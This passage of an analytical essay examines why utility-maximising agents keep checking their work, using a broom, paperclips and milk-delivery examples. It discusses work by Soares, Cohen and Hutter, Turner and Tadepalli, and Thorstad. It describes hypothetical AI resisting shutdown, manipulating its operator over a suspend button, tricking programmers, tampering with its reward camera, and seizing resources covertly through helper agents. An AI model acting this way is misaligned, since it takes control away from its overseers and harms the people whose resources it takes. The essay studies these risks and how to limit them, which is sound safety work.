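Δp × (s − f) > c.

When success is worth 1 and failure 0, this becomes Δp > c. To avoid a utility loss c of one millionth, the agent would then accept at most a one-in-a-million rise in the chance of failure. Because utility has no natural unit, only the ratio of c to the difference in utility between success and failure matters.

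Several things can count as a cost:

- Time: an hour of checking is a cost if the agent values an early finish or has another use for the hour. Neither is true of the broom.
- Effort and materials: electricity, water and wear on machinery count if the utility function includes them or the agent needs them for something else.
- Other goals: a broom that also has a floor to sweep gives up some sweeping with every pail it fetches. Economists call the value of the best alternative an agent gives up its opportunity cost.
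- Harm from the step itself: another pail could tip the cauldron over.

The broom's 0–1 function counts harm only if it lowers the chance of success. Any other harm has to be given its own value. MIRI contrasts this function with part of the owner's, which assigns 1 to a full cauldron, −10 to a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 to a death. Suppose another pail would raise the chance of a full cauldron by 0.0005. By the owner's values, it is worth pouring only if it adds less than 1 in 20,000 to the chance of a flood. If the danger is a death, the limit is 1 in 2 billion.

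People sometimes confuse a cost to the agent with a cost to somebody else. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, wrote that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never stopped optimising. The bill may be a good reason for the owner to switch the machine off, but the machine has no reason to save electricity unless its utility function includes the bill or it expects a high bill to interfere with its task.

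Other readers in the group suggested giving the AI a fixed budget of energy or computing time. A budget limits how much the agent can check, but it doesn't make the agent stop early. If an agent has five kilowatt-hours and uses two to finish its task, it will spend the other three on checks, since it has no use for leftover energy. If each kilowatt-hour has a price, the agent will stop as soon as the next check is worth less than the price of the energy it needs.

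The rule also requires Δp to be a rise in the probability of success, not just in the agent's confidence. Counting paperclips can raise the chance that there are 32 only if the agent would act on a shortfall. Bostrom explains this through the standard definition of the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding with the information than without it. Information that will never affect a decision has a value of zero. If the paperclips have left the factory and the agent can't replace them, a recount has no value under a 0–1 utility function, though it may make the agent more confident.

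*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that act on stored information and can check it first. In its model, higher stakes do not always lead to more checking. Suppose an assistant is about to pay a bill and assigns a 10% probability to having remembered the wrong account number. Not paying would mean a loss of 1. A check always passes a correct number, but also passes a wrong one 10% of the time.

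If paying the wrong account costs less than 1, the assistant should pay regardless of what the check shows, so the check is worthless. If the mistake costs 10, the check is worth 0.81. If it costs more than 91, paying is too risky even after a pass, so the assistant should skip the check and refuse to pay. The broom has already filled the cauldron, so it can't withdraw from its task in this way. Raising the stakes while the burden of a check stays the same can therefore only make it check more.

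### How many recounts?

Suppose an agent has filled an order for exactly a million paperclips but still sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that it made an error. Success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. Each recount has a 50% chance of catching any remaining error, which the agent then corrects with no further loss of utility. The first recount adds 0.0005 to the probability of success, the next adds half as much, and the *n*th adds 0.001/2^n.

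| Recount | Doubt afterwards | Gain from this recount, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 250 |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | 31 |
| 9 | 1 in 512,000 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024,000 | 0.98 |
| 19 | 1 in 524 million | 0.0019 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,049 million | 0.00095 |

If a recount has a disutility of one millionth, the agent makes nine, because the tenth would gain slightly less than that. If the disutility is one billionth, the agent makes 19. If it is zero, the agent never stops, since every recount gains something.

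Cutting the utility lost per recount by a factor of a thousand therefore adds only ten recounts. Even if each recount lost 10^−30, the agent would make only 89. Once it has stopped, it also has little reason to try anything more ambitious. If each recount loses a millionth, the agent stops after nine, and removing all the remaining doubt would gain less utility than two more recounts would lose. No further precaution that loses more than that can be worthwhile, however effective it is. A small loss is enough to make this agent behave quite sensibly, provided that it applies to every kind of precaution the agent could take.

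A risk of harm can also make the agent stop recounting. Suppose recounts have no other drawback, but each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys the paperclips and ends the task for good. The sixth recount reduces the doubt by about 1.6 in 100,000, but the seventh would reduce it by only 0.8 in 100,000, which is less than the risk of fire. The agent therefore stops after six, even though its utility function values only success. It would then look for a check with no risk of fire.

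A real computer would eventually stop recounting even if recounting used no resources, because it stores numbers with limited precision. A program that stores the probability of success in the standard 64-bit format would round it to exactly 1 after about 45 recounts, and would then calculate no further gain. But this stopping point depends on which number the program stores. If it stored the probability of failure instead, it could make more than 1,000 recounts before that number rounded to zero.

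These results depend on how fast the doubt falls. Suppose the agent doesn't know how good its counting method is and considers every detection rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. On average, the share of errors that survive *n* recounts is 1/(n + 1). The first recount still halves the doubt, but the second removes only a third of what is left, and the third only a quarter. At a cost of one millionth, the agent makes 31 recounts instead of nine. At one billionth it makes 999 instead of 19, so lowering the cost adds many more recounts than before.

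### Errors that every recount shares

Recounts keep halving the doubt only if each has a fresh chance of finding the error. Suppose one-tenth of the original doubt, or 1 in 10,000, comes from the possibility that the camera shows paperclips that are not there. Looking through the same camera again will not reveal this error. At a millionth per recount, the agent still makes nine recounts, but its doubt is then about 1 in 9,800 instead of 1 in 512,000.

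A shared error makes more recounts pointless, so the agent stops recounting at this point. It still has a reason to try a different kind of test, such as weighing the paperclips, which could expose the faulty camera. If the test were perfect, removing this doubt would be worth 100 millionths, as much as 100 recounts would use up.

Bostrom's hallucination is an extreme case of a shared error, because it could affect every test the agent runs. If no observation could expose the hallucination, and nothing the agent could do would make success more likely, then checking would be worth nothing and the agent would stop, even though it still had doubts. Bostrom's argument therefore works only if better equipment might reveal the hallucination. In the passage that IEET summarises, the AI builds a huge computer to clarify its thinking, which helps only if clearer thinking might uncover the mistake.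 That seems possible for an agent that suspects a flaw in its reasoning, but less so for one that suspects all its senses at once.

### Which instructions end the checking

Bostrom limits his claim about the 32 paperclips to an agent that gives up nothing relevant by carrying on. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, argues that discussions of superintelligence often neglect what an agent has to give up. Something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting it. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, more certainty about the paperclips would be useful to the agent, but that doesn't show that pursuing it is rational.

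Gallow also proves that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour one of them and infinitely many favour the other. This applies to checking and stopping, so a maximiser will check for ever only if it has a goal that favours checking, such as the broom's.

One reply is that checks will have low costs for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says costs will be low is assuming something about what the agent wants. This is correct for costs in utility. More intelligence could still reduce the electricity or time that a check takes, which would lower the cost for an agent that dislikes using them. In the recount example, though, even a thousandfold saving leads to only ten more recounts.

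Gallow's example of a harmless goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. An agent that wants only this has no reason to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. This is a good argument about what the agent does before the delivery. But once the milk seems to have arrived, checking no longer delays anything. The agent might have left the milk at the wrong house, in which case it could still deliver another quart, and a late delivery is better than none.

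Making the agent care less about the future doesn't necessarily help either. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts later gains at a constant rate would not eventually stop gathering resources, because the present value of later losses shrinks at the same rate. The same reasoning applies to checks. If the gain from a recount tomorrow will exceed the loss by tomorrow's standards, discounting both equally leaves the gain larger.

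A small change to Gallow's instruction works better. Suppose the agent's task is to deliver the milk and then shut down, both as soon as possible. Every minute of checking delays the shutdown, so checking has a downside for as long as the agent keeps running. The more a minute's delay matters compared with a failed delivery, the less the agent checks. If delay matters too much, the agent may shut down without fetching the milk.

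A deadline removes the benefit of further checks rather than adding a downside to them. If the milk has to arrive within ten minutes, after ten minutes the agent has either succeeded or failed, and no later check can change the result. If the milk seems to arrive after six minutes, the agent can still spend the other four on checks. After the deadline, it may also doubt its clock. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that time remains and an independent one-in-a-million chance that the delivery failed, another check is worth at most one billionth of the value of success. In principle that is still a reason to check, but almost any downside would outweigh it.

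The deadline has to specify when the outcome is judged. An instruction to have milk in the fridge within ten minutes and keep it there includes a time limit, but the agent can still fail next week. The red car that nobody is ever allowed to paint blue raises the same problem, because someone could paint it at any later time.

| Instruction | Checking after the task looks finished |
|---|---|
| Make exactly a million paperclips | Continues unless something else makes it costly |
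| Bring milk as soon as possible | Has no cost in delay after the delivery |
| Bring milk and shut down as soon as possible | Costs the agent time until it shuts down |
| Bring milk within ten minutes | Has almost no value once the ten minutes are over |
| Keep this car red for ever | Always has some value |
| Make ten million paperclips every year | Competes with the following years' production |

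A repeated goal gives an agent both a deadline and a reason to be careful. An agent that must make exactly ten million paperclips every year can't change last year's total. During the current year, it could in theory take over the Earth's resources to confirm the count, but the attempt might provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen disaster, and either would threaten production in later years. Suppose the agent expects 100 more successful years, each worth 1, and a huge checking project would raise this year's chance of success by one in a billion. If the project has even a 1-in-10-billion chance of ruining all the later years, the expected loss is ten times the expected gain.

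This argument is convincing for huge projects, but it doesn't rule out one more recount on an otherwise idle computer, which nobody would resist. It also depends on how much danger the agent expects. An agent that thinks it can defeat any resistance has less to fear, and because it cares about later years, it may even have a reason to secure them in advance.

The most familiar reason to stop is that other goals compete for the same resources. Almost nobody spends a day checking that the front door is locked, because they have better things to do. An agent with other goals will do a recount only if it is worth more than any other use of the same resources. A broom that also has a floor to sweep will stop filling the cauldron when further sweeping is worth more than another pail of water.

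But the broom may also finish the floor. It would then have some doubt left about both tasks and no other use for its time, so it could go back and forth between them. If one of its goals has no limit, such as making as much money as possible, that goal could occupy it indefinitely, and it would stop checking but keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single goal can keep an agent busy if it can never be certain of having achieved it. But the agent must also have resources it has no other use for, and a way of using them that reduces its doubt by enough to outweigh any loss in expected utility.

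## How small gains can lead to large side effects

In Disney's *Fantasia*, the enchanted broom carries water until the workshop floods. The argument so far does not imply that a maximiser would do that kind of damage. A maximiser with some doubt left and nothing else to do might just recount its paperclips, which would be only a nuisance. Three more claims connect small gains in certainty to large effects on the world: extra resources can increase certainty, harms that the utility function leaves out don't lower the agent's expected utility, and a shutdown would make success less likely. All three hold for the broom, but not for every maximiser.

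### What the broom's utility function leaves out

The broom's function has no penalty for a flood or a death. Its owner, Mickey Mouse, would count a full cauldron as 1, a flood as −10 and a death as −1,000,000. In MIRI's transcript, his function also gives +0.2 if the outcome is funny, and the real list is much longer. On these numbers, a funny outcome is worth 200 times as much to Mickey as removing the last 0.1% of doubt that the cauldron is full.

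Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. Pouring water all night would raise its confidence to 99.97%, but would certainly flood the workshop.

| | Broom's expected utility | Mickey's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Pour all night | 0.9997 | 0.9997 − 10 = −9.0003 |

The broom pours, because 0.9997 is more than 0.999. Mickey loses over 14,000 times as much as he gains.

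Soares finds two faults in the program. The function is missing terms, and the broom maximises it, which makes the broom's goal open-ended and lets small errors in the function grow into large ones. A broom that stopped at 99% with the same terms missing would fetch only a few pails, and the floor would probably stay dry. The maximiser keeps looking for better options, so it reaches some that Mickey never considered when he wrote the function.

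Soares also quotes a more general explanation from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. The broom's score depends on the water in the cauldron but not on the water on the floor. If every extra pail makes a full cauldron slightly more likely, the broom maximises its expected score by carrying all the water available.

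Russell is right to say only "often". The broom's function also omits the colour of the workshop walls, but the broom has no reason to repaint them, because no colour makes the cauldron more likely to be full. An omission leads to harm when the harm is a by-product of something useful to the agent, or when avoiding the harm would take effort.

### Taking resources from elsewhere

Most ways of failing have a remedy that uses resources. Extra water can make up for a leak, computers can search for a mistake in a count, and guards can stop a saboteur. An agent has no reason to take more resources once it owns enough for every useful remedy. Until then, it will compare the extra certainty with what it loses by taking them, and it loses nothing if the only people harmed are those whose welfare its utility function leaves out.

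In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a 2015 model of such side effects by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns at least as many resources as the agent puts in. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it gain utility elsewhere, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but its utilities for the region's best and worst states differ by only c, the same result holds whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

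A broom that is 99.9% sure of success can gain at most 0.001 in expected utility by becoming more certain. If its utility function also rated an emptied workshop just 0.002 worse than an intact one, the broom could never justify emptying the workshop to be surer that the cauldron was full. A small penalty is therefore enough to protect something from an agent whose task is nearly certain to succeed. But the utility function has to include everything worth protecting, and Mickey would find it hard to list it all. An agent that scored a point for every pail could gain much more than 0.001, so the same small penalty might not restrain it.

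### Why the broom resists the off switch

Mickey could let the broom run and stop it if the water starts to rise. But if the broom understands that a shutdown makes a full cauldron less likely, it can raise its expected utility by preventing the shutdown. Russell says that a capable system will want to continue existing and to acquire resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Soares suggests that such a system might copy itself to the internet or trick its programmers into thinking it is safer than it is.

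The incentive to prevent a shutdown can be very small. Suppose the cauldron is full and the broom's only remaining use is to refill it if it leaks. If a shutdown would lower the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.8%, preventing it raises the broom's expected utility by 0.001. The broom's utility function doesn't include Mickey's annoyance, so this gain may be enough to make the broom resist the shutdown.

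Soares then tries to write a suspend button into the function. The broom scores 1 if the button is off and the cauldron is full, 1 if the button is on and the broom is suspended, and 0 otherwise. The broom's expected score can now depend on whether the button is on. Suppose it can fill the cauldron with probability 0.999 and suspend itself with probability 0.9999. Its expected score is 0.0009 higher if Mickey presses the button, so it has a reason to make him press it. If suspension were less certain than filling the cauldron, it would try to keep him away from the button. It might also suspend itself while a helper it had built went on carrying water, in case it was wrong about whether Mickey had pressed the button.

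The next version removes the incentive to influence Mickey by adding a constant to the score for suspension, chosen so that both tasks have the same best expected score. In the example, the constant is −0.0009, which makes both tasks worth 0.999. But the broom also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Soares points out that it behaves as though the chance of anyone pressing the button were zero. It would approve a software update that deleted the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignored the button.

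Soares wants an operator to be able to switch between the two goals, and the system to have no incentive to control which goal is active. He also wants the system to protect the operator's ability to switch if the system's normal work might damage that ability. As of 2017, MIRI had not found a way to get all three at once.

Some goals avoid part of the problem. An agent that wants to deliver milk and then shut down, both as soon as possible, has no reason to resist a shutdown once the milk seems to have arrived, unless reducing its remaining doubt about the delivery is worth the delay. Until then, it has the same reason as the broom to stay on.

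### A camera and all the energy on Earth

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, study agents that must learn their goal from what they observe. A reinforcement learning agent, for example, receives a number called a reward and learns to act in ways that raise it. The designers mean a high reward to indicate that something in the world is going well. But the agent may conclude that the goal is the reward itself, and no observation can prove this wrong.

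Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in an article on the technology site The Decoder, explain the idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera. At first, its rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera records. The agent can test which one determines its reward by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If it does, its reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on it will try to control what the camera records.

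Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to increase the probability that the camera sees a 1 for ever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans could damage the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk. It would therefore compete with humans for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and if it won, we would have none left to survive on.

The argument depends on the long time horizon but not on an unlimited score, since the reward in this example has a maximum of 1. If the camera has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking each year, it will almost certainly survive this year, but its chance of surviving 1,000 years is only about 37%. Halving the yearly risk would raise that to 61%. An agent whose reward depends on the distant future therefore has much more to gain from protection than an agent with a cauldron to fill by noon.

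In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen examines the paper's six assumptions about an advanced agent that plans over the long term:

1. It is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself.
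4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, such as taking control of the signal, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
6. It can probably beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen describes how some of these assumptions could fail. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might never consider that its reward comes from a memory cell in a computer, which would violate the third. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes, because even a short experiment may take too much of that time. Designers could make the fifth less likely to hold by shutting the agent and its operator in a sealed room and ending the task if anything breaches the seal.

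Cohen puts the chance that humanity survives such AI at no more than 61%, using estimates he considers optimistic. His figure includes the possibility that laws or other interventions prevent anyone from building it. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and even if they are badly wrong, the argument can still be sound for an agent that meets all six assumptions.

A deeper disagreement is whether reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, note that rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. Cohen replies with an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what produces points and then do that. This argument is convincing for the games, but Cohen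 further assumes that the agent will discover that the same strategy works elsewhere.

### When a seizure of resources is worth the risk

An attempt to take all the energy on Earth could fail, and humans would probably respond by switching the agent off and undoing its work. A maximiser has to count this risk even if it cares nothing for the humans. Suppose an agent with a 0–1 utility function is 99.9% sure of success and considers seizing some resources. If the seizure works, its chance of success rises to 99.9999%. If the seizure fails, the agent is left with nothing. Where r is the probability that the seizure works, the agent should try it only if

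r × 0.999999 > 0.999, which means r > 0.999 / 0.999999 ≈ 0.999001.

To be worthwhile, the seizure must be more than about 99.9001% likely to work. Even if a successful seizure guaranteed success at the task, it would have to work more than 99.9% of the time. The agent should never accept a risk of losing everything that is greater than its existing doubt about success. If recounts have reduced that doubt to 1 in 512,000, as in the paperclip example, it should refuse a seizure that has a 1-in-500,000 chance of failure.

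Suppose an agent's utility is linear in paperclips, so that twice as many are twice as good. It is sure of having a million, and it could try to seize enough resources to make 10^30, with probability r of success. It should try if r × 10^30 > 10^6, which holds whenever r is above 10^−24, or one in a trillion trillion.

In the table below, a failed seizure always leaves the agent with nothing. The camera agent counts only 1,000 unbroken years as success.

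| Agent | Expected utility without the seizure | Expected utility if it works | Lowest acceptable chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 99.9% likely to succeed | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 99.9001% |
| Camera with a 37% chance of lasting | 0.37 | 0.999999 | 37% |
| Task 1% likely to succeed | 0.01 | 0.999999 | 1% |
| Unlimited paperclips | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^−24 |

A bounded utility function makes an agent cautious only when it already expects to get close to the maximum. If humans are about to cancel a task and the agent sees only a 1% chance of success, it has little to lose by taking risks. A very high bound also makes little difference. If the paperclip agent's utility stopped rising at 10^30 paperclips, the agent would still accept odds of one in a trillion trillion.

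The calculation also assumes that failure is a disaster for the agent. But Mickey might catch the broom stealing water, lock it in a cupboard and leave the full cauldron alone. If a failed theft only lowered the chance of the cauldron being full from 99.9% to 99.8%, the theft would be worth trying with slightly better than even odds of succeeding. If failure didn't affect the cauldron at all, any chance of a successful theft would be enough. An agent with a nearly finished task is therefore safest when a failed seizure would put that work at risk.

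### Agents with almost no risk of failure

Requiring a 99.9001% chance of success rules out most plans that people could carry out against determined opponents, but a much more capable agent might meet that requirement. If a seizure has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing, its expected utility in the first example is 0.999999 × 0.999999, or about 0.999998. This is better than 0.999, so the maximiser goes ahead. In his sixth assumption, Cohen similarly expects a sufficiently advanced agent to beat us in a contest for resources and infrastructure. He does not claim this of an AI with only human abilities, and says that taking over the world appears to be hard.

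The plan must be nearly riskless, and the agent must be confident that it is. A plan with 20 steps, each independently 99.99% reliable, works only about 99.8% of the time. To pass the test, each step would have to be about 99.995% reliable. An agent that worries about faulty cameras and mistakes in its own reasoning should have the same worries about a plan to defeat humanity.

But the agent has options between one enormous gamble and doing nothing. It could rent another computer, build a spare sensor or buy more water, and nobody is likely to resist any of these. If each step adds some certainty and is very unlikely to provoke a response, the agent can take many of them and gradually use a lot of resources. It can also try to hide what it is doing. Cohen argues that a scheme to gain power would have to avoid detection until humans could no longer stop it, and that it could include helper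 agents which carry on after the original is switched off. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt that an agent of limited ability would attack openly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would accumulate resources slowly or secretly.

### Do most goals lead to power-seeking?

The examples so far each start from a particular utility function, but Turner and Tadepalli consider many. They use a version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and a maximiser goes left only in the two where death gets the 10. In the other four, it goes right and stays alive. Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking because a living Pac-Man has more options.

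Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose an agent can end up in a small set of outcomes, A, or a larger one, B. Its choice depends on a setting, such as a utility function, and swapping the values of outcomes produces variants of that setting. Suppose there are *n* ways of swapping values that each turn every setting favouring A into one favouring B, and that the resulting settings are all different. Then at least *n* times as many variants favour B as favour A, since each variant that favours A can be matched with *n* different variants that favour B. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2 because death can swap values with either fruit.

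Turner and Tadepalli show that the result covers agents that don't maximise expected utility, including agents that minimise it, agents that merely choose better options more often, and agents that take the best of a few random draws. It also covers satisficers, which accept any option that meets a threshold, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of their options. A satisficer that accepts any ending worth at least 3, choosing at random if there are several, is certain to survive under two of the six assignments. It has an even chance of surviving under the other four, so death is never the more likely ending.

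These results are less striking than they may sound. Two of the three endings involve survival, so the maximiser, the satisficer and an agent that picks an ending at random each survive two-thirds of the time, averaged over all six assignments. The theorem shows that if an agent's choices follow the values its designers assign, and most outcomes require survival, then most assignments lead it to survive. It doesn't show that maximising itself makes Pac-Man more likely to survive.

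Turner and Tadepalli apply the same reasoning to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with many rooms. An agent that has left the first room can reach many more screens than one that has stayed, so most rewards for the final screen favour leaving. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, and changing the rewards could not make it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, was much better at exploring. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be easier to redirect towards different outcomes, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

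The researchers label part of this argument as speculation and acknowledge that their results do not prove that anyone will build dangerous AI. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that does the same thing whatever its setting. The tendency may also be harmless if the AI's goals match human interests. If a map-making robot shared our interests, for example, the researchers would want it to prevent its own deactivation.

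### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad argues that theorems like these give little direct support to the claim that AI will disempower humanity. That claim requires many kinds of agents to pursue power far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe. Like Gallow, he points out that agents may not pursue everything they would find useful. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

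Thorstad's most detailed criticism concerns the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and an earlier theorem by Turner and others about maximisers. He objects that we can learn almost nothing from either about what designers will choose. In the model, an agent strips the region where humans live if it gives that region a low weight, but its designers could set the weight high. In the theorem, most ways of rearranging the rewards favour survival, but designers don't choose an arrangement at random. Thorstad compares this with someone deciding whether to help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the moral values of these acts would make something other than helping the best choice, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

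Thorstad's other main objection is that the results depend on how one counts states. The earlier theorem treats shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose designers replace it with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move freely and do harmless things such as counting sheep, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off, but then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do. If the number does determine it, designers can easily make agents harmless. This seems a serious problem for using the theorem to predict behaviour, though it doesn't affect the proof.

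Thorstad also discusses the later paper by Turner and Tadepalli. He says their conjecture about advanced reinforcement learning goes well beyond what they prove and needs its own argument.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the broom argument, because it works out the consequences of a function that someone has written and doesn't depend on a claim about most possible functions. But it can't show that designers will write functions like the broom's, and Thorstad doubts that such threats would remain after simple technical fixes. One of his suggestions is to bound the utility function, which helps under the conditions in the seizure example.

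Another option is to have the agent estimate γ, the probability that humans would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ. If stopping has a γ of 1, an agent that is 99.9% sure of success would reject even a riskless seizure unless the seizure's γ were above about 99.9001%. Multiplying by γ² instead would raise that threshold to about 99.95%. Either rule would block nearly all seizures if the agent's estimates were honest and accurate. But if γ depended on what humans said afterwards, the agent would have a reason to influence their verdict, just as the broom had a reason to influence whether Mickey pressed the button.

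### Utility functions with restraint built in

In expected-utility theory, a utility function can value everything that happens along the way, including what the agent does, as well as the final state of the world, such as how much water is in a cauldron or how many paperclips exist. A maximiser can therefore care about how it completes a task as well as whether it does.

Mickey could give the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full at noon and the broom has carried no more than ten pails, and 0 otherwise. After the tenth pail, the broom has every reason to stop, because an eleventh would certainly reduce its score to 0. It is still a maximiser, and its preferences can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Mickey could also have it do whatever an unrestrained broom would do if that kept the floor dry, and otherwise stand still. Or he could limit the actions available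 to it. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat any human without trying to distract its opponent.

Such rules can have loopholes. If the limit of ten pails covers only the broom's own actions, the broom can build a second broom to carry the rest. Mickey could forbid that too, but he would have to think of it first. If the rule instead requires the broom to ensure that nobody ever floods the workshop, the broom has a reason to control anyone who might.

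Cohen makes a similar objection to an "impact measure" that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. The measure is meant to limit an agent's effect on the world by rewarding it for keeping a safe state, such as the one it started from, within reach. Cohen argues that more control over the world would help the agent protect that state. A rule about the agent's own conduct seems less likely to give it a reason to seek control. If the broom has already carried nine pails, more power won't change that number, and the broom can stay within the limit by standing still.

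An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore not necessarily try to take everything. But almost any behaviour has a utility function that fits it, even that of a robot that only twitches, so the existence of restrained functions doesn't show that developers will succeed in building agents that have them. Companies will often want restraint, since few would want a trading program that broke the law to raise its profits. But results are usually easier to judge than conduct. Mickey can see whether the cauldron is full, but he has to watch the broom work to enforce the limit of ten pails.

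## Agent designs that would settle for good enough

Mickey could change how the broom chooses instead of trying to list everything it must avoid. "Mild optimisation" is Yudkowsky's term for the aim of building an agent that does a task well enough and does not try to do better. Such an agent might be fairly safe even if its utility function had gaps, because it would not search hard enough to find them.

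As the broom example shows, a bounded utility function doesn't make an agent settle for good enough, so researchers have looked for a different rule for turning expected utilities into choices. The main candidate designs are satisficers, quantilizers and the newer aspiration-based agent, which aims for expected results within a target range.

### Simon's threshold

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, a word he made from "satisfy" and "suffice". According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015), he wanted a model of rational choice that suited the limited information and computing power of real organisms. His main simplification was to judge a payoff only by whether it reaches a threshold. A house seller who satisfices accepts the first offer above a set price, without waiting to see every bid.

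Simon's satisficer saves effort. People who work on AI safety hope instead that an agent will leave the rest of the world alone once it reaches its threshold. Whether it does depends on where the threshold goes in the formula.

Suppose an agent makes paperclips and nine are enough. A designer could cap the utility of every outcome at 9 and have the agent maximise E[min(paperclips, 9)], where E means expected value. This agent gains nothing from a tenth paperclip in itself, but it is still a maximiser and will keep recounting its nine paperclips as long as recounting doesn't lower its expected utility. Alternatively, the designer could leave the utilities uncapped and have the agent accept any option for which E[paperclips] is at least 9.

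A satisficer, in the sense used here, is content once its expected utility reaches a set threshold. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes one with a threshold of nine paperclips that is 90% sure it has made ten. Its expected number of paperclips is nine, so it does not recount. An agent that maximises expected utility, with utility capped at nine, would value the same situation at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and could gain up to 0.9 by becoming more certain.

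In the hospital example, a satisficer with a threshold of 99.5% would accept either the old procedure, which cures 99.9% of patients, or the new one, which cures 99.95%. With a threshold of 99.92%, it would have to use the new one. An improvement matters to a satisficer only if it moves an option from below the threshold to above it.

But a satisficer can also be content with absurd gambles. One reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten, so it passes the threshold of nine even though the agent is practically certain to end up with nothing. If utility were instead capped at nine, the gamble would be worth almost nothing.

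A designer can avoid both problems by combining capped utilities with a threshold. In Yudkowsky's version, the car-painting AI accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car. Wild gambles fail this test, and the AI has no need to raise the probability above 95%.

### Learning what is good enough

So far the agent has known its chances, but a learning agent has to discover which options reach the threshold. Researchers often study this as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Reverdy and colleagues show that several satisficing versions of this problem are equivalent to standard maximising ones. They also find that a player who must be certain that a machine is good enough keeps trying the others for ever, though less and less often, while one who needs only a set level of confidence, such as 95%, can stop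 after a finite number of tries.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a learner that gives each option a score of

(share of past trials) × (average result − threshold)

and takes the option with the highest score. The hospital shows what this rule does with a small improvement. Suppose both procedures have been in use long enough for their average results to match their true cure rates.

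| Threshold | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | Keeps the old procedure if more than about 53% of past patients had it |
| 99.92% | Settles on the new procedure |
| 100% | Keeps using both, with the old one for a third of patients |

With a threshold of 99.5%, both procedures are good enough, and the learner stays with the familiar one unless the other has a sufficiently larger surplus. If the threshold is raised to 100%, both scores are negative. A smaller share of past trials brings a negative score closer to zero, so the learner keeps returning to the procedure it has tried less. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues likewise found that exploration does not settle when the target cannot be reached, and that adjusting the target based on the results reduces the learner's losses.

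The learner with the 99.5% threshold passes up an improvement that has no downside, but it would stop doing so if its designer tuned the threshold for performance. The paper defines the optimal threshold as the midpoint between the best option and the second best, and only the best option can reach that level. The tuned agent therefore settles on the same option as a maximiser.

### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

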